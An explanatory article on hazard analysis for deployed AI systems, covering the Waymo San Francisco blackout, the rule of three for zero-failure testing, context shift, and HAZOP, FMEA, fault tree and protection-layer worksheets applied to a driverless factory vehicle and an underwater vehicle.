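# Hazard analysis for deployed AI systems when failure data are scarce and conditions change

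## What hazard analysis does, and why failure counts run short

Hazard analysis is a structured search for ways a system could cause harm. Engineers do it before they have many cases of harm to count, ideally while they can still change the design. A team describes the system, then writes down what could go wrong with each part, what would follow and what would stop it. Most of the methods come from aerospace, the chemical industry and the military, and regulation does much to keep them in use. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, note that hazard analysis is more common in regulated fields such as aerospace, car making, finance and health care.

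Some developers now apply the same methods to AI systems, which have short accident records. By the time a model has built up a longer record, its developer may have replaced it or its users may have started using it for new tasks. Testers should therefore run the system many times before release and count how often it fails, but even a long series of tests without a failure supports a weaker claim than most people expect.

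### Loss, hazard, failure and risk

A loss occurs when something people value, such as a life, a building or a private record, is damaged or destroyed. A hazard is a state of the system or its surroundings that can lead to a loss. In *STPA Handbook*, a manual for one of the newer hazard analysis methods, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of a nuclear power plant, where the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and how near the next town is. They reserve the word "hazard" for states that designers can do something about, which excludes the wind.

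A failure is narrower than a hazard. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) uses the definition from an international vocabulary of software engineering, under which a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function, or cannot perform it within specified limits. A failure mode is a particular way in which a component or process step stops doing what it should. A brake that never engages and a brake that never releases have both failed, but in different modes and with different results. Brake failure is only a possible cause of a hazard. The hazard would be a car too close to an obstacle, whatever the cause. Leveson and Thomas list confusing failures with hazards as a common beginners' mistake.

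Risk combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write it as the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of violations. They add that the average can mislead for AI agents, because most failures do little damage and a few do a great deal.

Losses can occur without any failure, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, including its traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and sometimes to ask a remote employee for confirmation. The company's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation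 at once that the requests piled up, and some cars waited in already jammed streets. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections, and about 70 remote dispatchers on duty at any time for the whole fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles, which makes roughly one dispatcher for every 36 cars.

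On this account, the signal detection and the confirmation request worked, and the dispatchers did their jobs. The hazard was a car standing in an intersection, and the possible losses included a late fire engine. A city supervisor, Bilal Mahmood, claimed that stalled cars had kept emergency vehicles from reaching the burning substation, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, observes that some robotaxis blocked others, and suspects that Waymo's approach treats each car as independent when it belongs to a wider system.

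However, the claim that every part worked comes from Waymo. CBS News also reports that the cellular network went down and cut cars off from their base, which would count as an ordinary failure if the system boundary includes the network. Pan and colleagues give a clearer, hypothetical example. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong, but no component appears to have failed when examined alone.

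### Random and systematic failure

Hardware wears out, and a manufacturer that has watched thousands of relays knows roughly how many will fail in a year, even though nobody can tell which one will fail next. Khlaaf traces the hardware safety methods to measurements of these random failures, which engineers summarise in figures such as the mean time between failures.

Software does not wear out. When it fails, the cause lies in the design, the data or the specification, and the failure recurs under the same conditions. Engineers call this a systematic failure, which ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines as having a definite cause that only a change to the design, the documentation or a similar factor can remove. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time, and every copy of the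 program contains the fault.

Trained models also fail systematically, and they are harder to inspect. According to Khlaaf, a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so engineers cannot find its faults by examining the design. Suppose a model misreads every invoice that puts the day before the month. If 1% of a firm's invoices use that format, the model fails on 1% of all invoices. This failure rate depends on the firm's invoices as well as the model. If the firm wins customers abroad and the share rises to 30%, the failure rate also rises to 30%, even though the model has not changed.

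Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same request may go wrong one time in ten. That rate applies only to that request under those settings, and another request may have a different rate, so the failure rate is still not a property of the component.

Leveson and Thomas argue that failure probabilities assume random failures, and that software and people do not fail randomly. Pan and colleagues still use failure probabilities, but require every reliability claim to include a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. The two positions are closer than they seem, because work arrives in a more or less random mix, and an unchanging fault produces failures at a steady rate while that mix stays the same. A failure rate for a trained model can therefore be meaningful, but it describes the model together with its operating conditions,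 so engineers cannot apply it to another product as they would a relay's failure rate.

Analysts also can't multiply such failure rates unless the failures are independent. If two relays each fail once in a thousand demands, independently of each other, they fail together once in a million. But if two copies of one model each fail at that same rate and always on the same cases, they fail together once in a thousand, so the second copy doesn't reduce the risk. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together, and they advise against multiplying component reliabilities unless evidence supports independence.

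Calculating a failure rate also requires a measure of exposure, such as distance driven. Pan and colleagues reanalysed disengagements, the occasions on which a self-driving test car leaves autonomous mode, in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 and its competitor Zoox had 58, but Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per thousand miles against Waymo's 0.083. Incident stories usually lack an exposure figure, so Pan and colleagues use them to sort causes and not to calculate rates. After the San Francisco outage, even the number of failures was hard to get. SFist reports that a Waymo attorney declined to tell regulators how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret.

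### The rule of three

Suppose the testing conditions are ideal: failure is clearly defined, the number of trials is known, and the trials are independent and resemble the real work. The testers run n tasks and see no failures. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. They need to know how high p could be before luck stops being a believable explanation.

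Each task succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians stop believing in luck when this probability drops below 5%. The largest p that survives solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Hence

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The approximation is slightly too high for short tests (30% at n = 10, where the exact figure is 26%), but the error hardly matters beyond a hundred trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley titled "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" Even a substantial test of 10,000 tasks with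 no failures leaves a bound of 3 in 10,000. A service that handles a million tasks a day could therefore fail 300 times a day and still be consistent with its test results.

| Clean tasks in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound still allows, at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
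| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as much testing, which is manageable for modest targets. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the exact version of the bound to a learned control policy in a simulated robot task, and needs about 45 episodes without a failure to certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. For very rare failures, the testing becomes impractical. The best-known example is the number of miles a self-driving car would need to drive to demonstrate its safety. A single failure in 10,000 tasks raises the bound from 3 to about 4.7 in 10,000.

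The rule gives a cautious upper bound on the failure rate, not a forecast of it. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback compare the rule with Bayesian methods, which start from a prior (a statement of what one believed before the test) and update it with the results. They warn that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later calculations. After 10,000 clean tasks, a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely gives an expected rate of about 1 in 10,000, or 100 failures a day, compared with 300 at the upper bound. Another standard "neutral" prior, named after Harold Jeffreys, gives about 50. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend putting real prior knowledge into the calculation, but people often lack such knowledge about a new kind of AI system.

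The bound from a clean record also assumes that the testers' checks catch every failure and that the runs are independent. If the checks catch only half of all failures, the bound doubles. If 10,000 runs consist of 100 tasks attempted 100 times each, and every task either always succeeds or always fails, the repeats add no information, so n is really 100 and the bound is 3%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds repeated attempts like these behind some AI developers' published results and cautions against treating them as independent trials. It adds that a reported 0% without a denominator does not even establish that the count was exactly zero. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of how much evidence it takes to certify agents that act in many steps, warns of attempts that share a hidden cause. The San Francisco cars'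 7,000 crossings were not separate trials for this reason, since every car that requested confirmation waited in the same queue.

### When conditions change

Other statistical methods improve on the rule of three in some respects. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the probability that the next input will produce a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. Testers can update the bound as results come in and stop once it falls below a chosen threshold. The guarantee holds for any distribution of test inputs, but it applies only to further inputs from the same distribution. It does not cover a context shift, meaning a change in users, inputs, tasks, permissions or surroundings after the test.

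Take the 10,000 clean tasks again and let 5% of the new work come from conditions that nobody tested. The overall failure rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = 0.95 × (rate in tested conditions) + 0.05 × (rate in untested conditions)

The test bounds the failure rate in tested conditions at 0.0003, but the rate in untested conditions could be anything up to 1. With 5% of tasks in untested conditions, the bound on the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.0003 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5.03%. At a million tasks a day, this raises the maximum from 300 failures a day to about 50,000.

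More testing under familiar conditions barely lowers the bound on the overall failure rate. Another ten million failure-free tasks from the familiar 95% would reduce it from 5.03% to just over 5%. A hundred failure-free tasks from the new conditions would limit the failure rate there to 3% and reduce the overall bound to about 0.18%, although confidence would drop from 95% to nearer 90% because both limits would have to hold at once. Those hundred tests can be run only if somebody has noticed that the new conditions exist.

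If a milder shift changes only the proportions of the tested kinds of task, and none becomes more than ten times as common as in the test, the bound grows at most tenfold, to 3 in 1,000. The 5% figure is a worst case. Engineers may expect far fewer failures if they have good reason to think the new work resembles the old, but the 10,000 clean tasks don't help establish that resemblance.

Waymo had made such an assumption about its confirmation requests. Waymo says it set them up during early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages; afterwards it began refining them to match its current scale. Pan and colleagues propose that test evidence expire whenever the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change. By the same logic, evidence should also expire when the size of the fleet changes.

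### What a qualitative analysis gives

Unlike a count of failures, a hazard analysis identifies the hazards, their possible causes, the safeguards and the assumptions on which the safeguards depend. Leveson and Thomas turn each hazard into a constraint by inverting it, so that "a car stands in an intersection while it waits" becomes "a car must not stand in an intersection while it waits". Engineers use the constraint and the hazard's possible causes to derive test cases, such as several hundred simultaneous requests, and warning signs to monitor in service.

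The results go into a hazard log, a maintained record of hazards, causes, safeguards, assumptions and owners. An invented entry for a robotaxi fleet might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A car stands in an intersection while it waits for a human reply |
| Possible losses | Late ambulances and fire engines; collisions |
| Cause | Many cars ask at once and the queue outgrows the staff |
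| Safeguards | The car pulls over when no reply comes in time; reserve staff |
| Assumption to watch | Requests per minute stay below what the staff on duty can answer |
| Review when | The fleet grows by a quarter, or waiting times pass a set limit |
| Owner | Head of remote assistance |

Smith recalls that he and Matt Wansley had called for emergency planning that covered lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants before the outage made this entry easy to write, and they didn't need a failure count to do so.

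Keeping a hazard log up to date is dull work, and teams do it unevenly. Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people who deal with harms from AI systems, out of 37 they had approached. The interviewees described spreadsheets that someone has to update by hand and that make it hard to trace a hazard through to the system as built. One said that as soon as a review ends, the next must begin. Some organisations had been discouraged from looking for hazards, since a written record could make them culpable later. Eight people found through personal contacts cannot represent an industry, but the complaint about updating matters because a log that nobody updates won't reflect the changes in context it is meant to track.

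Hazard analysis alone does not establish how often a hazard will occur. A hazard log may record a likelihood beside each hazard, but that figure has to come from failure data or somebody's judgement. The entry above shows how a blackout could strand cars, but not whether this will happen twice a year or once in twenty years. Khlaaf calls the likelihood of failures in AI systems an open problem, and teams that must rank their hazards often rely on judgement, using categories such as "occasional" or "remote". A short log also does not prove that a system has few hazards, since the team may have overlooked some.

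What a team overlooks depends partly on the unit its method examines. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each component can break, such as a car's signal detector or radio link. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "more" or "late" to each process step, which would lead it to consider what happens when more requests than usual arrive. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method of Leveson and Thomas, examines control actions, including a correct confirmation that arrives too late. Task analysis breaks a person's work into steps, such as a dispatcher reading a request, looking at the camera picture and answering. Scenario methods start from a whole situation, such as a blackout across a third of a city, and follow what the system does in it.

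## A factory transport vehicle: guide words, failure-mode tables and protection layers

A small driverless flatbed vehicle carries raw materials to the machines in a manufacturing cell and finished parts on to the next station. It navigates with cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, instead of following wires or magnetic tape. It has to avoid people, pallets, moving equipment and other vehicles. A trained model makes every steering and speed decision, and engineers cannot inspect it to find out why it made a particular one.

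In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Colin Chambers (2025) analysed this vehicle with four established industrial methods, each adapted to AI. He used HAZOP and FMEA to list what could go wrong, a fault tree to trace the causes of a collision, and layer of protection analysis to judge whether the safeguards were enough. He calls the worksheets conceptual, and he left out hardware faults to concentrate on the AI. Chambers is a risk assessment specialist at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE funded the work, but his conference slides carry a disclaimer that the contents are not necessarily HSE policy.

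### From a guide word to an action

In a HAZOP, a team divides a design into small parts called nodes. For each node, the team picks a parameter, which in a chemical plant might be flow or pressure, and pairs it with a guide word such as "no" or "more". "No" and "flow" give the deviation "no flow". The team then asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow, which safeguards exist and what else is needed. The answers fill one row of a worksheet, and the team moves on to the next pairing. A HAZOP requires a description of the design and people who know it well, but no failure data.

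The traditional guide words suit quantities and timings. Chambers adds words for the ways trained models go wrong, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". In one row, the node is the vehicle's navigation system, the parameter is sensor input and the guide word is "misinterpretation". The deviation is that the vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space. Chambers presumably means that glare hides something standing on the floor, since an empty reflective floor is open space. The possible causes are glare and a sensor that is out of calibration. The vehicle could hit a person or a fixed structure, or stop the production line. The existing safeguards include a remote override and emergency stop buttons. He recommends checking the sensor data as the vehicle moves and testing the vehicle in all the environments it is likely to encounter.

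Engineers can act on this row by testing the vehicle on wet, polished and sunlit floors. The row also shows a weakness in the safeguards, because the override and the stop buttons work only if someone notices that the vehicle is about to hit something, and the vehicle will not slow down or raise an alarm if its model treats the path as clear.

The "overconfidence" row concerns a path planner that overestimates its clearance and attempts a risky manoeuvre because nobody properly validated its confidence scores. The "drift" row is less useful because the causes it lists are themselves general kinds of drift. Its deviation is that performance degrades until the vehicle moves erratically, and its causes include ageing equipment, a changed environment and "concept drift", where the patterns a model learned in training no longer hold. To derive a test or a warning sign from this row, a team would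 have to name something specific that might change, such as the lamps or the colour of the pallets. Another row in the same worksheet covers poor detection of dark objects, caused by unbalanced training data. By reading the two rows together, a team could foresee trouble if a supplier switched from pale wooden pallets to black plastic ones.

Chambers did not run a conventional HAZOP on the same vehicle for comparison. It might have produced some of the same rows, since teams have long used "other than" as a guide word, and a team asking how a sensor reading could be other than the true one would also have considered the shiny floor.

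### A table of failure modes

FMEA starts from the components. The US armed forces formalised it in 1949, and it later spread to space, cars, manufacturing and health care (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*). A team fills in a table with each component and its function, the ways it could fail, the cause of each failure, the effect on the system and the controls already in place. Teams can also fill in the table for the steps of a process, such as training a model.

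Many teams then rate every failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it is likely to occur, and for how hard it is to detect in advance. A detection rating of 10 means that detection is practically impossible. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and works on the highest numbers first. With ratings of this kind the method is often called FMECA, where the C stands for criticality. Chambers rated four failure modes of the vehicle:

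| Part of the vehicle | Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system | Misinterprets its surroundings | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| Data pipeline | Contaminated training data | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Navigation control unit | Planner fails to settle on an action | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Decision-making AI | Adversarial attack on the sensors | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

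An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to mislead a model, for example with a printed pattern that makes an obstacle hard to recognise. It has the highest severity in the table but ranks last. Its listed effects include failure to detect a real obstacle. The planning failure ranks one place higher, although its listed effects are poor routes, erratic movements and longer journeys. A team that followed this ranking and had time for only three of the four rows would address the planning failure but not the attack.

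A small change in one rating can also change this order. If Chambers had rated the attack's occurrence 3 instead of 2, its number would have been 10 × 3 × 8 = 240, and it would have moved from last place to second. Evidence is unlikely to settle whether 2 or 3 is right, because a new vehicle has no history of attacks and the chance of one depends on whether somebody decides to try. Younus and colleagues say that FMEA becomes speculative for systems with no failure history, and this applies to every occurrence rating in the table.

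Khlaaf goes further and considers FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for AI systems, because these methods assume random failures and do not cover the behaviour of the whole system. Chambers avoids part of this objection by listing behaviours, such as misinterpreting the surroundings, instead of the broken parts a hardware engineer would list. But he still needs an occurrence rating for each behaviour, and that rating depends on the factory.

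### Multiplying ratings

Better evidence for the ratings would not make it valid to multiply them, because the ratings are ordinal. They give only an order, but multiplication treats them as amounts. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad.

Suppose the team numbers the occurrence scale in the vehicle's table from 2 to 11 instead of from 1 to 10. Every failure mode keeps its place on the scale, but the four products become 378 for the vision system, 288 for the training data, 210 for the planner and 240 for the attack. The relabeling alone moves the attack above the planning failure.

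*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed" for this reason and three others. First, only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and none lies between 900 and 1,000. Second, very different failures can have the same number. A trivial fault with a severity of 2, an occurrence of 10 and a detection rating of 8 would score 160, the same as the attack. Third, the effect of a one-point change in one rating depends on the other two. One more point of occurrence adds 80 to the attack's number but only 42 to the planner's.

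These objections are decades old. Franceschini and Galetto proposed a way to rank failure modes without turning verbal ratings into arbitrary numbers in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (2001). Al-dalain, Beithou and colleagues still listed the ordinal problem among the method's weaknesses in *Enhanced Approach for Prioritisation of Failures in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2024).

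The statistician Donald Wheeler made the same case to quality engineers, and their replies include a fair defence of the practice. In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, Wheeler (2011) prefers to write the three ratings side by side as a code and sort by severity, then occurrence, then detection. This would put the attack at the top of the factory vehicle's list. One reader objected that a code of 811 then outranks 799, although the second failure is almost as severe and far more likely to happen unnoticed. Another, Tom Hopper, sorts failure modes into three severity classes and uses the risk priority number only within each class, partly because his customers in the car industry demand the number. William Levinson replied that, under the rules in FMEA books, teams must already deal with any threat to life whatever its risk priority number, and that the number is an aid to engineering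 judgement.

Hopper's version improves the result here. He reserves his top class, severities of 9 and 10, for injury or death, so the vision system's misinterpretation would come first and the attack second. The contaminated training data, with a severity of 8, would fall into the class for dissatisfied customers. But bad training data could make the vehicle fail to detect people in certain clothes, so the team would need to debate that score before sorting the failures.

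Most of the value of an FMEA probably comes from arguments like this one. Wheeler calls all risk priority numbers nonsense and says he never uses FMEA himself, but he grants that before production, when no data exist, going through one can reveal something the team has overlooked. A reader can check the causes, effects and controls in the table against the design, but can only redo the multiplication behind a risk priority number and see how the result changes if a rating moves by one.

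### One cause in two places

An FMEA team considers failures one row at a time and can miss how they combine. In a fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from a single accident, called the top event, and asks what could cause it. The analyst repeats the question for each answer and stops at causes that need no further breakdown, called base events. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur together. If the causes are rare and independent, their probabilities roughly add at an OR gate and multiply at an AND gate.

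The top event in Chambers's tree is a collision with a person or object. He traces this to failures of path planning, obstacle detection and the control system, and those failures to 11 base events such as concept drift, algorithmic blind spots and an inability to reconcile conflicting objectives. He gives no probabilities. One base event, insufficient or biased training data, appears at two places in the tree, which is perhaps its most useful detail. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause makes several parts fail together.

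Suppose, as a made-up example, that a collision happens only if the path planner and a backup obstacle detector both fail. Each fails 5% of the time for its own reasons and 5% of the time because of a shared gap in their training data, or about 10% overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives a joint failure rate of about 1%, but this ignores the shared cause. The gap alone makes both fail 5% of the time, and their separate causes raise the true rate to about 5.2%.

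This happens in plants without any AI. HSE investigated a petrol overfill in a unit that recovers vapour at fuel terminals. *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (HSE, 2023) traces it to overfill protection that was not independent of the ordinary control system, so the protection failed when the control system did.

### Counting the layers of protection

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) quantifies the protection that safeguards provide. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, credits its development in the 1990s to an American chemical engineering body and several companies, including Dow. The analyst takes one hazardous scenario and estimates the frequency of its initiating event, which is how often something starts the scenario with no safeguards in place. The analyst then estimates the probability that each layer of protection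 fails when needed. Multiplying the initiating event frequency by these probabilities gives the frequency of the accident, which the analyst compares with a target. If the result is too high, the plant improves a layer or adds one.

For ordinary equipment, engineers can calculate the probability that a layer fails when needed. Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per year, and a test every T years reveals them. A fault will on average have been present for half the interval, so the layer is out of action with a probability of about

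λ × T / 2

A sensor that develops one hidden fault in ten years and is tested yearly has an average probability of failure on demand of 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05. A trained model has no such steady fault rate, so whoever fills in the worksheet has to use judgement.

In the vehicle's first scenario, concept drift causes a navigation error that leads to a collision. Chambers assumes one such error every ten years, or 0.1 a year, and a target of 1 collision in 100,000 years. He credits four layers:

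| Layer | Probability of failure when needed | His note on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection that puts the vehicle into a safe state | 0.1 | May fail with the main AI if both trained on similar data |
| Remote override by a human operator | 0.1 | Operator may be tired or slow |
| Separate LiDAR-based collision avoidance | 0.01 | Different sensor and algorithm reduce shared failures |
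| Hard-wired emergency stop button | 0.1 | Independent of the AI software, but an operator has to press it |

The calculation is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target.

The notes in the last column have no effect on this result. Chambers warns that the anomaly detector may fail together with the main AI, then multiplies by its full 0.1 as if it could not. Suppose instead that the drift which misleads the main AI also defeats the anomaly detector and the LiDAR-based layer. Neither then offers any protection, and their probabilities of failure become 1:

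0.1 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.001

This is one collision in 1,000 years, a hundred times over the target.

The worst case is a change that misleads both the vehicle's main AI and its backup. Using a different kind of sensor for the backup helps, since new lamps might confuse a camera but leave a LiDAR unit unaffected. But the main AI already uses LiDAR alongside its cameras, so the two systems are less different than they sound. A new glass partition or a polished floor could mislead both, because laser light passes through glass and bounces off a polished floor.

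Partial overlap is more realistic, and it turns out to be nearly as damaging. Let c be the share of navigation errors in which the anomaly detector and the LiDAR-based layer both fail for the same reason as the main AI. In the remaining errors the layers fail independently. The yearly frequency of collisions is then

0.1 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.1 × 0.01] × 0.1 × 0.1

With c at 10%, the result is about 1 in 10,000, ten times over the target. The vehicle meets its target only if c is below about 0.9%. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence would take about 330 navigation errors with no joint failures. Each vehicle makes only one navigation error every ten years, so engineers would have to provoke the errors deliberately, in tests that resemble future changes in conditions.

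The 0.01 for the LiDAR-based layer is also generous by process-industry standards. In his 2020 paper, Chambers allows no value below 0.1 for a protection layer that does not conform to the industry's functional safety standard. A factory vehicle may fall under other standards, and he does not say whether the LiDAR system conforms to one. With 0.1 instead, the vehicle only just meets its target, even if all four layers are independent.

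### Two layers that need an operator

The remote override and the emergency stop share no software, and the emergency stop does not depend on the AI. But neither works until a person notices the danger and acts. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016), a talk on human reliability, sets out three rules for a protection layer. The layer must be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers. It must be able to prevent the accident by itself, which for a human layer means that the person can detect the problem, work out what to do and do it. Documents must prove both. Chambers says HSE would not accept the claim for a layer if the operator relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, acts through equipment that belongs to another layer, or has other demands on their time.

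The vehicle worksheet does not settle any of this. The remote operator may be watching images from the same cameras that misled the vehicle. One person may be responsible for both the override and the button. If two people are involved, both may be waiting for an alarm that the anomaly detector should have raised. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* also requires the operator to complete the action within the time available. A vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second, roughly walking pace, covers three metres in two seconds, and a remote operator may need longer than that to look at a screen, understand it and respond.

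HSE guidance gives 0.1 per demand as the typical probability that an operator action fails, and 0.01 as the best. Crediting the override and the button separately gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the worksheet assumes the best case for the human part of the system. If one missed warning defeats both layers, they should count once, at 0.1. The results then look like this:

| Assumption | Collisions per year | Compared with the target |
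|---|---|---|
| All four layers independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | A tenth of it |
| The two operator layers count as one | 1 in 100,000 | Equal to it |
| Anomaly detector and LiDAR-based layer fail with the main AI | 1 in 1,000 | 100 times over |
| Both of these problems | 1 in 100 | 1,000 times over |

The override and the stop could still earn separate credit if the remote operator had an independent ceiling camera, a floor worker stood beside a button, each had time to act, and neither relied on the other's alarm. That arrangement would come close to two independent layers, but the plant would have to show that it runs this way on a night shift. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, argue more broadly that existing ways of evaluating risk leave out how people, technology and organisation interact when AI assists operators in safety-critical work.

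### The numbers that go in

The second scenario in Chambers's worksheet begins when a person unexpectedly enters the vehicle's path. It includes two safeguards that use no AI: a safety laser scanner that forces a stop, and physical barriers. The worksheet estimates one collision in ten million years, against a target of one in a million years. However, Chambers assumes that a person steps into the path only once in ten years, which seems low for a vehicle that has to avoid people as part of its daily work. If it happened once a week, the same safeguards would result in about one collision in 20,000 years, some 50 times the target rate. The worksheet may also count the barriers twice. If once in ten years is the rate with the barriers already in place, it already reflects their effect, and they should not be counted again as a safeguard.

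A worksheet may also leave out some of the ways a collision can start. In his 2020 paper, Chambers gives the example of a fuel tank that can overflow for five different reasons. An analyst who considers each reason separately and designs for the worst would specify an extra safeguard that may fail up to about 17 times in 1,000 demands. Adding the five together, as at an OR gate, shows that the safeguard must fail fewer than 5 times in 1,000. The vehicle's HAZOP lists five deviations and its FMEA four failure modes, most of which could end in a collision, but only drift and the unexpected person have a line in the protection-layer worksheet. If there were ten such lines at one in a million each, they would use up the whole target.

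Professional analysts make these mistakes too. After petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005 and the vapour exploded, British fuel storage companies sent their own LOPA studies to HSE. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined 15 of them. Many did not show that the layers were independent, and often the same level sensor or controller seemed to serve more than one. Analysts usually gave an operator's response to an alarm a failure probability of 0.1, copied from the standard without supporting evidence. One company even claimed credit for staff training. The companies' estimates of the combined frequency of initiating events ranged from about 0.0002 to 12 a year, although all the sites stored flammable liquids in tanks. Real differences between the sites probably explain only part of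 this range.

Only one of the 15 studies tested how sensitive its conclusion was to its assumptions, and it varied only one input. Yet such a test takes minutes, as the table of collision rates above shows, and readers can use it to see which assumption needs evidence. For the factory vehicle, the most important assumption is that the software layers are independent.

### Drift and reassessment

Chambers similarly concludes that teams cannot assume that protection layers are independent, because AI failures can spread across software boundaries. He recommends combining algorithmic, human and physical safeguards. He also finds that most of the AI-related hazards began in the data pipeline or the algorithms, which is unsurprising because the study excluded hardware.

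Chambers also concludes that data quality and concept drift keep changing the risk, and that people often notice only after a potentially critical incident. A worksheet completed before the vehicle enters service will therefore go out of date. Younus and colleagues observe that organisations often treat FMEA as a compliance exercise and don't update the documents. Chambers wants teams to reassess the risk throughout the vehicle's life instead of assessing it once, supported by drift detection, bias audits and predefined conditions for retraining.

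But he also warns that both periodic and triggered reassessments can miss risks that change over time. A yearly review can miss a change that occurs in March and causes a collision in April. A triggered review happens only if the change is detected, and a drift detector trained on the same data as the main AI may overlook the changes that matter. A plant can rely less on the detector by adding triggers that people can see for themselves, such as new lighting, a resurfaced floor, a different pallet supplier or a rise in the number of emergency stops.

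Chambers presents the case study as practical evidence for the adapted methods, but he calls them only a first step and suggests them for simple AI systems. The case study shows that an engineer can fill in the worksheets for a vehicle like this and use them to identify specific tests and safeguards. But he did not check the worksheets against observed failures. He reports no log of collisions, near misses or emergency stops, so readers cannot tell which of the predicted problems occur in practice, or how many others the four methods missed.

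## An underwater vehicle and a driverless truck: hazards that begin in data and training

Chambers's failure-mode table for the factory vehicle has a single row for contaminated training data, which doesn't separate the mistakes of the people who collected, labelled or cleaned the data. Other analysts have split that row into many. They treat the making of a model as part of the system, so they list separate causes and safeguards for a labelling mistake or a badly chosen training setting.

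### An underwater vehicle on three levels

In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) analysed an autonomous underwater vehicle that docks itself on command, using a camera to find the dock. YOLO, a widely used object-detection model, locates objects in the images, and the vehicle plans its path from their positions. They call their method HILLS and present it as the first HAZOP-like method to consider explicitly how a trained model behaves internally.

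Qi, Conmy and colleagues apply guide words at three levels. The system level covers the user, the hardware and the data passing between components. The lifecycle level covers making the model, such as collecting data, labelling images and choosing training settings. The inner level covers the model's parts, such as the layers that extract features from an image. They call a problem at the lifecycle or inner level a latent hazard, because it can't damage anything until the hardware acts on it.

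Some guide words needed new meanings. For example, "less", which meant too little of an additive in a chemical plant, here means too little data. The authors also added words such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed" (altered by an attacker).

The deviation "wrong extracting" connects the system, model and lifecycle levels. At the system level, the vehicle crashes or fails to turn at an obstacle, possibly because the model misclassified the camera image. Inside the model, "wrong extracting" means that the layers pick out the wrong features and the output is wrong. One listed cause is a wrong hyperparameter, a setting that developers choose before training, such as the number of training rounds. At the lifecycle level, this becomes the deviation "wrong setting", caused by human error. The suggested safeguards are a sanity check on the setting and explainability tools that estimate which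 layers contributed most to the wrong output.

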